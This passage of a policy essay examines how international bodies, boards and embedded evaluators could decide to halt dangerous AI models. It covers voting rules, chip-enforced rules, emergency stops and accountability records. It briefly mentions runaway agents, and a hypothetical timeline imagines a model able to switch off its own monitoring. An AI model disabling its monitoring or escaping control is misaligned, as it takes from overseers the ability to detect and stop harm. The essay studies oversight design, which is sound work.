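Scher and colleagues modeled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has the opposite default. When one country requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and a country under suspicion could not block one with its vote alone. No government has ever made such a request, so nobody knows how well the rule would work.

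An international body can keep a country from judging its own case by making it abstain. The UN Charter requires this of Security Council members in some votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes. On a council of two countries, however, the accuser would then decide alone, which the accused would never accept. The founders would need to add at least a few other members whom both countries trusted to judge such cases.

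The draft has other protections against cheating. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. Other member countries would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States would still have its own evidence, and the veto would look suspicious. This is similar to Acheson's idea that inspections matter most as a warning.

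### Thirty days without permission

If waiting would create a security risk, the draft also lets the director-general immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The Council's speed matters because a fixed limit on computing gets weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued despite the agreement's restrictions on research, a limit that the Council left unchanged for two years would allow models as capable as those that needed nine times as much computing when the limit was set.

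The 30-day power is a sensible compromise between consent and speed. However, Council members can veto the technical body's decisions, and it is unclear from the draft whether one of them could cancel an emergency change on the second day. It is also unclear from the article on emergency changes whether the director-general could reissue the same change on day 31. Allowing this would make a temporary power permanent, but otherwise a country that opposed the change would only have to wait a month.

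She would answer mainly to two governments. Since the Council acts by consensus, neither could dismiss her alone, but either could block her second term. She might therefore hesitate to use her emergency powers against one of them near the end of her first term.

Any country in the agreement can raise a concern about another's compliance by first notifying that country. This procedure is meant to settle disputes before anyone takes unnecessary "protective actions", and a country can also use it to complain that another has misused such actions. If a country or group tried to build superintelligence, enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting the project, so an unsettled dispute could itself be dangerous.

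Countries outside the Council have no vote, though the Council can invite some of them to take part in its debates. They would join for security and for access to AI chips, which the agreement denies to countries that stay out. Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the atomic energy agency's Board, but no government has a veto on that Board. A country such as India would accept limits that the United States and China could change without its consent. The draft addresses the dilemma of 1946 for two countries by giving them vetoes, and relies on incentives and pressure for other countries.

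### Rules that a chip enforces

A vote matters only if someone carries out the decision. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a way to build some of the enforcement into AI chips. Each chip would have a second, tamper-resistant processor that could prove what the chip had been used for and guarantee what it would do in future. Governments could agree on a set of rules, and the processor would make the chip follow them.

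Updates to the rules would need approval. Broadly, each approving government would hold a secret digital key, and the processor would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them. If all *n* governments must sign, each has a veto. If any *k* signatures are enough, *n* − *k* + 1 governments can block an update by refusing to sign. For example, if five of seven governments must sign, any three can block an update.

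Aarne and Petrie consider requiring either consensus, which protects against abuse, or a supermajority. They also consider updates that expire and a baseline set of rules to fall back on, which would also serve as a bill of rights. Suppose all seven governments agree at the start that their chips may run existing models but may not train larger ones without approval. They later adopt a more detailed set of rules for one year. If they can't agree to renew it, the chips return to the baseline. A government that dislikes the new rules can therefore refuse to renew them and keep using its chips, but only within the baseline limits.

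Expiry also weakens the joint-decision trap that kept Europe's farm policy in place, because a policy that lapses has to win support again every year. But the baseline then becomes the default, so governments would fight over what it contains. If the baseline were very loose, any government that wanted looser rules could get them by refusing to renew.

The governments also have to trust the hardware. In one option in the paper, two rival blocs would each build a security processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device could lock itself if the results didn't match. Each bloc would in effect have a veto, because a mismatch would stop the chip. Other countries could trust the device too, as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

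Routine checks could reduce the number of decisions that need a vote. Inspectors might take apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be about 95%. The checks wouldn't require anyone to accuse a particular country first, so there would be no accusation to veto. But random checks can't find ordinary chips that a government has stockpiled in secret, so the body would still need some way of ordering an inspection.

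### Vetoes, majorities and double majorities

The best argument for a veto is that it helps secure governments' consent, because a government that gives up control of an important technology wants to be sure that its rivals can't turn the rules against it. Majority voting among countries is also only weakly democratic. In the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote, countries with only about 8% of the world's people could in principle form a two-thirds majority.

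The argument against a veto is that, like any unanimity rule, it does not protect people from a failure to act. If one government vetoes a halt and the model then causes a disaster abroad, the victims will have been exposed to a risk they never agreed to take.

To compare the rules, suppose seven governments vote on new limits. Each has a 0.9 probability of supporting a necessary limit and a 0.2 probability of supporting an abusive one, which would help some countries at others' expense. In the first pair of columns, all seven decide independently. In the second pair, four are allies who always vote together.

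| Votes required | Necessary limit passes | Abusive limit passes | Necessary, with four allies | Abusive, with four allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 48% | almost never | 66% | 0.2% |
| Any five | 97% | 0.5% | 90% | 10% |
| Any four | 99.7% | 3% | 90% | 20% |
| Three of the four allies and two of the other three | 92% | 0.3% | 87% | 2% |

If the governments vote independently, requiring five votes is far better than requiring all seven, because it passes twice as many necessary limits and almost no abusive ones. If four of the seven are allies, the same rule lets through 10% of abusive limits. That figure understates the danger, because the allies would be much more likely to support an abusive limit that helped them. The Soviet Union was worried about this kind of majority in 1946.

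The last row shows a double majority rule, which requires a majority within each of two groups. It passes nearly as many necessary limits as the five-vote rule, and far fewer abusive ones when the allies vote together. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer has a similar rule. Two-thirds of its members can vote to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new limits bind every member, even those that voted against them. In practice, the members have always reached consensus. The voting rule may have helped, since a country that could not block a decision alone had a reason to negotiate.

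Weighted voting is another option, but it can give one member an effective veto. In the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16.5% of the votes and the most important decisions require 85%, so it can block them alone. If votes in an AI body were allocated by computing power, the United States would probably have even more influence, and China would have little reason to join.

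None of these rules avoids the problem of two dominant countries. If the groups in a double majority were the United States with its allies and China with its allies, each leader might control its group's vote, and both would again have vetoes. Double majorities are more useful when each group includes several countries willing to disagree with its leader.

The voting rule can also vary with the decision. Acheson's point applies to punishment, because outvoting a nuclear power does not make it comply. A formal veto over punishment may only acknowledge a power the country already has. But inspectors can collect evidence without defeating anybody, so a majority, or even a single country's request, could be enough to order an inspection. A country might still refuse to let them in, but everyone would know it had.

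### Who approves the facts

Governments can also disagree about whether there is a danger. In climate policy, scientists write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus. The scientists can reject changes that contradict the full report. In 2014, governments removed charts comparing emissions by countries' income levels from one summary. The charts remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

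This procedure gives every government something like a veto over the summary. Negotiation is slow and some inconvenient material is lost, but a government that has approved each sentence can't easily dismiss the findings later.

Governments nominate experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, but its independent authors have the final say over the text. The members of the UN's AI panel also serve as individuals. A government can't delete a chart from a report that its officials don't have to approve, but it can more easily ignore the report.

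Independent authors would be especially useful for the institution that the leaders proposed in September, because somebody has to determine when a model has crossed a threshold. If governments voted on that, the developer's home government could dispute the evidence and block or delay the meeting. If a scientific panel decided by majority, the meeting would take place even if that government objected. Governments could keep their vetoes over what to do next, so joining would not commit them to accept a punishment.

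The scientists would still need access to the model, and governments could try to influence the panel by choosing its members. If the panel called too many meetings, governments might stop taking them seriously. But a needless meeting does much less harm than a needless halt, so the panel could safely call a meeting on weaker evidence than governments would need to stop a model.

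## Rules that let a body act fast and answer for it

Few of the plans for national and international bodies include a rule for handling a warning that arrives outside working hours, or for deciding who is accountable if no one acts on it. Other institutions have been working out such rules for centuries. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty precedents, from the Roman tribunes' veto to automatic halts on stock exchanges, alongside their own proposal for AI. They call the precedents illustrations, not evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

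### Four tests of an answer

If somebody asks an AI company who can stop a dangerous model, the company may reply that safety is everyone's responsibility. Rosenbacke and colleagues would publish that as a non-answer. They think an answer must include a named person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement took effect, a number that an outsider can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. (An honest admission that nobody has used or tested it also passes.)

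This hypothetical answer would pass: "Since March 1, Maria Lund has been able to halt any release. She has reviewed 14 releases, changed three and stopped none. An outside observer watched her test the halt procedure in May."

The tests are better at exposing evasion than bad judgment, since Lund could pass all four and still be wrong about every model. They are also hard to apply to a board, because Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person and explicitly rule out a committee. A board could come close to meeting that requirement by making one officer responsible for the first response to a warning and each member responsible for her own vote.

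### Access without the power to stop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that AI companies had to slow down. AI was speeding up AI research, and he feared that a more capable version of OpenAI's runaway agents could do catastrophic damage. As a first step, he wanted each company to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and the training process. He committed Anthropic to this immediately and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

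Anthropic carried out much of the offer within five weeks. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its approval to publish.

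OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same access, but in November the company signed narrower agreements with four evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell short of Altman's promise. One of the four, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In many cases OpenAI also approves the evaluators' team members and chooses which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

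Rosenbacke and colleagues think that even full access would leave out what makes bank supervision work. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay to punish her. She can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows what comes next. She can also take actions such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk and a right to publish has none of these advantages. Anthropic admits that the parallel with bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

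Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluator into a supervisor by giving it independent funding and the authority to stop a company from training with more than a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or running autonomous agents outside a closed test environment. Whoever held this authority would not report to the company's chief executive.

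Evaluators can at least disagree in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated AI research and found that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size. The criticism was useful, but METR had no power to delay anything because of it.

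A body may have that power and not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, but it never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. The United States also supervises its banks closely, but several failed that spring because nobody had forced them to fix their problems in time. Once they had failed, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer together took extraordinary measures over a single weekend to keep the panic from spreading (Tarullo, 2026).

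### A stop that expires

A temporary stop lets one officer halt a model for a few days, and only the board can extend the halt. It is meant for warnings that arrive weeks before the board's next meeting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest precedent. Its chairman can act alone in an emergency, although those powers did not give him better information.

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) warns against giving any one person a veto, because that person may act from bias, politics or self-interest. A short time limit addresses much of this concern, because a bad decision lasts three days instead of a year. But an officer could get around the limit by ordering a new stop every three days, so the rules should forbid a second stop based on the same evidence.

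Rosenbacke and colleagues want a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, but the one independent body they describe in detail could not extend one. Their term sheet gives this body five to seven members, who would judge companies' answers to questions about control and publish updates every six months. It would issue a statement when somebody used a stop, but it would not regulate companies or evaluate models. Founders who want the emergency stop would need to create another board or give this one more power.

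### Triggers fixed in advance

A body that fixes a trigger in advance doesn't have to argue during a crisis about whether to act. American stock exchanges adopted automatic halts after the 1987 crash. In March 2020, steep falls in share prices triggered 15-minute halts on four days, without anyone having to decide to stop trading. China introduced automatic halts in January 2016, but its regulator suspended them after they stopped trading on two of the first four days. Critics thought the halts had made the panic worse, because investors who saw one coming rushed to sell first.

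Share prices are much easier to measure than the progress of AI. Amodei also wants a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modeled on the treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. This objection is strong against monitoring from a distance but weaker against a supervisor inside the company, who can read the training records.

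Narrow triggers are also easy to avoid. Sahoo and colleagues want committees that could veto the transfer of AI research to military uses. Their sample trigger covers research with a direct application to autonomous weapons, but only if a defense agency funded it, a defense organization approached the researcher, or the publication explicitly discusses weapons. A researcher without military funding or contacts could escape review by not mentioning weapons in the publication.

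A developer isn't bound by a trigger that it can revise alone, though it makes sense to revise a policy as knowledge improves. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety measures by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model at the third level without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in 2024, and that the current version did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

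Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the supervisor check whether a trigger has been met and publish any change to how it is measured. They accept that this shifts where human judgment is used but doesn't remove it. Sahoo and colleagues are more optimistic. They say the nuclear non-proliferation system has automatic consequences for violations, but the International Atomic Energy Agency's slow votes on Iran were not automatic.

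### Deadlines and the burden of doubt

A deadline is much more useful if the rules specify what happens when it passes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want concerns to go from a named senior person in the company to its board and then to an independent body, with a time limit for each step, but do not say what happens when a limit expires. The simplest rule is that the concern automatically moves to the next step. If each step had 24 hours, a warning that everyone in the company ignored would reach the outside body in two days. The company could still hand over thousands of pages in the last hour, so the body needs a way to extend a halt while it reads them.

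They also want companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a generation every four months, and its only review team needs five months for each. The team finishes reviewing the first generation five months after it is built, but finishes reviewing the fifth nine months after it is built. By then the company has built two more generations.

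Under the proposed remedy, the company would commit in advance to which checks must be complete before the next major step. The builders would then have to wait for the checkers, but the remedy could fail if the company defines a complete check too narrowly. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let the independent body define it.

If halting a model takes fewer votes than resuming its use, a halted model stays halted when members are closely divided. In the earlier nine-member calculation, the best rule needed only four votes for a halt, so resuming would take six. Four stubborn members could therefore keep a harmless model off the market indefinitely. If each halt expired after a month, they would at least have to vote for it again, and the rules could also require new evidence. The case for unequal thresholds rests mostly on arithmetic, because there is little record of bodies using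 them.

### Commitments that wait for enough signatures

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that commitments to stop training or releases should take effect only when a set number of companies have signed. The first company to sign then risks little, because it won't have to pause alone.

The number of companies required to sign matters a great deal. If five companies each have an independent 80% chance of signing, all five sign only 33% of the time, but at least four sign 74% of the time. Requiring all five gives each company a veto, but if only two are required, the other three might take the business that those two give up.

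Treaties differ in how many countries must ratify them before they take effect. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer needed at least 11 ratifications, from parties responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. It took effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after governments adopted it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, because all 44 countries it names must ratify it first. AI companies would need advice on antitrust law before signing anything that restricts their output.

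### Recording who decided and why

Rosenbacke and colleagues want each important decision recorded before anyone carries it out. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Somebody would add the outcome later. The public would see a summary, while the supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names so that a junior employee could object without being punished. The name of anyone who overrode a warning would be public.

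Each board member would write down her reasons before the vote, because that timing fits the psychological evidence on accountability. If something later went wrong, Rosenbacke and colleagues favor judging the decision rather than its outcome. They warn against judging by results, citing surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

With practice, members can learn to meet a requirement for written reasons with stock language. A member could copy the same cautious paragraph into every file. Reviewers could look for this by checking whether her reasons address the specific warning she was considering.

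Publishing overrides can put some pressure on decision-makers even when the overseer cannot stop them. In Sweden, senior judges give a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound before parliament votes on it. The government can ignore the opinion, but the public can see that it did. An AI company could likewise disclose when it rejects a supervisor's advice, while withholding dangerous technical details. The pressure will probably weaken if overrides become routine.

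### Checking decisions not to act

People often ask a regulator to justify giving an order, but seldom to justify not giving one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. They consider unused powers the most familiar failure in banking, and Credit Suisse is their main example.

A supervisor may receive too many warnings for anyone to review every response. Suppose she dismisses 400 in a year, ten of them wrongly, and a reviewer rereads 40 chosen at random. The sample has about a 66% chance of including at least one of the ten. That is probably enough to discourage carelessness, though not to catch every mistake. The review could also lead her to order too many stops if she expects to be faulted only for dismissing warnings, so the reviewer should examine her stops just as closely.

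A fast appeal protects a developer from a mistaken stop, and it may help a private body survive a court challenge like the one FINRA faced. But if only developers can appeal, the body will have the same lopsided incentives as the European Commission. The founders could correct this by letting testers appeal when the officer rejects their warnings. They would have to limit this right to recognized testers, or a rival company could flood the body with appeals.

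### Who pays and who can dismiss

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a pooled fund, so that no company directly pays the people who inspect it. Under their term sheet for an independent body, AI companies and investors would provide the money, no contributor could provide more than 20%, and two years of funding would have to be in place before the body published its first judgment. The 20% limit requires at least five contributors, so if there were only five and one left, the fund would need a replacement.

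A nonprofit evaluator can also raise its own money. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Raising its own money gives an evaluator more freedom to criticize a company, but the funding may depend on keeping its supporters happy.

A body's independence depends on who manages it and who can remove its members, as well as who funds it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a team with its own managers and budget checks software that could endanger astronauts' lives. Members of their proposed body would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove someone. This keeps AI companies from dismissing a critic, but if most members become lazy or captured, nobody outside can remove them. The body would dissolve if no company or fund took part for two years, but that rule wouldn't protect against bad judgment while companies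 or funds still took part.

Current arrangements for evaluators are weak by this standard, because Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic does require its embedded evaluators to own no shares in the company and be financially independent of it, according to Clubic.

### Who gave the board its power

Even a fast, well-funded board needs the authority to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether AI companies should be allowed to police themselves, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his own company was winning the race. Amodei later accepted part of the point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In his second essay, he proposed legislation that would include embedded evaluators and speed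 limits. Mowshowitz supports outside audits of companies' risk reports but asks who would do them and what would happen after a bad one.

Even with the companies excluded, the body could lack public representation and include members with conflicts of interest. The independent body in the term sheet would have members from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. The term sheet reserves no seat for the general public. It also bars any fund that the body judges, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the biggest funds own shares in nearly every large company, so an investor without a conflict of interest could be hard to find.

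Sahoo and colleagues argue that the people most at risk should lead veto bodies. They propose fixed terms, public meetings, appeals, and members who are elected by research communities or appointed openly. Their sample university committee has eight members, including two community representatives, and needs five votes for a veto. The two representatives fall well short of leading the committee, because they can start a case but need three more votes to win it, and they can't block a veto on their own.

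Their sample charter allows 30 days for a decision. They consider this modest because research often takes years, but 30 days would be far too long when the model is already on the market.

They support the case for a veto with a simple formula. If *n* people share responsibility and α measures how well they coordinate, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ = α^(n − 1) / n.

Sahoo and colleagues set α at 0.95, which gives six people an enforceable share of about 13%. They then set the share at 100% once a veto exists, which assumes what they want to show. If they applied the same formula to their eight-member veto committee, whose members also share responsibility, the share would be only 9%. Recorded votes and reasons are meant to deal with this problem, and a committee needs them whether or not it has a veto.

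### Seventy-two hours

The following made-up timeline combines several of these devices. A model is already on sale, and a board of nine oversees it.

| Time | What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | An outside tester reports that the model can switch off its own monitoring. All nine members receive the warning automatically | The tester, for the evidence |
| Hour 2 | The duty officer orders a 72-hour stop and records her reasons | The officer |
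| Hour 48 | The developer's time to reply runs out | The developer |
| Hour 70 | Members submit written reasons and vote. Four votes extend the stop by 30 days | Each member, for her own vote |
| Hour 74 | The officer's stop ends unless the board has extended it | The board |
| Day 5 | The board publishes the votes and reasons, without dangerous details | The chair |
| Day 14 | An outside panel decides any appeal. The extended stop remains in force until then | The panel |

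Suppose first that the warning is a false alarm. At hour 30 the developer shows that the tester used an outdated version of the monitoring software. Six members vote at hour 36 to lift the stop, so customers have been without the model for 34 hours. The officer's record shows that she acted on a credible report from a recognized tester, and she keeps her job.

She will need that protection. An officer as accurate as each member in the nine-member example would be wrong in 72% of her stops, mainly because so few models warrant one. Only 18% of the stops that the board then extended would be needless. If the public treated every false alarm as a scandal, she would soon learn to wait for the board.

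Now suppose the danger is real, but the officer does nothing because she thinks the report is weak. She records that opinion at hour 2. The warning also went to the members, so they still vote at hour 70 and can order a stop themselves, though by then the model has been running for almost three days. A reviewer later compares the officer's reasons with the tester's evidence.

The automatic vote makes a large difference. Suppose again that a third of the damage from a dangerous model occurs before the board can vote, and also that a needless 72-hour stop costs a tenth as much as a needless halt, and the officer and members make mistakes independently. With the other figures from the nine-member example, the expected losses are:

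| Arrangement | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|
| Officer alone, with no board | 3.9 |
| Board alone, with no officer | 3.9 |
| Officer first, and the board votes only if she ordered a stop | 3.3 |
| Officer first, and the board votes either way | 1.7 |

The officer and the board do much better together than either does alone, but most of the benefit disappears if the officer can keep a case from reaching the board. It would also be smaller if they relied on the same misleading report.

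Finally, suppose the officer orders a stop, and four board members vote to extend it while five vote against. The model stays off the market for another 30 days, even though a majority opposed the extension. The developer appeals, and by day 14 the outside panel finds that the evidence met the published trigger, so the stop continues. Before the 30 days end, one of the four concludes from new tests that the developer has fixed the problem. Only three members now support another extension, so the model returns to the market.

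If the first vote had been three to six, the stop would have ended at hour 74. If the model had then caused serious damage, the six would have had to defend the reasons they wrote before they knew the result.
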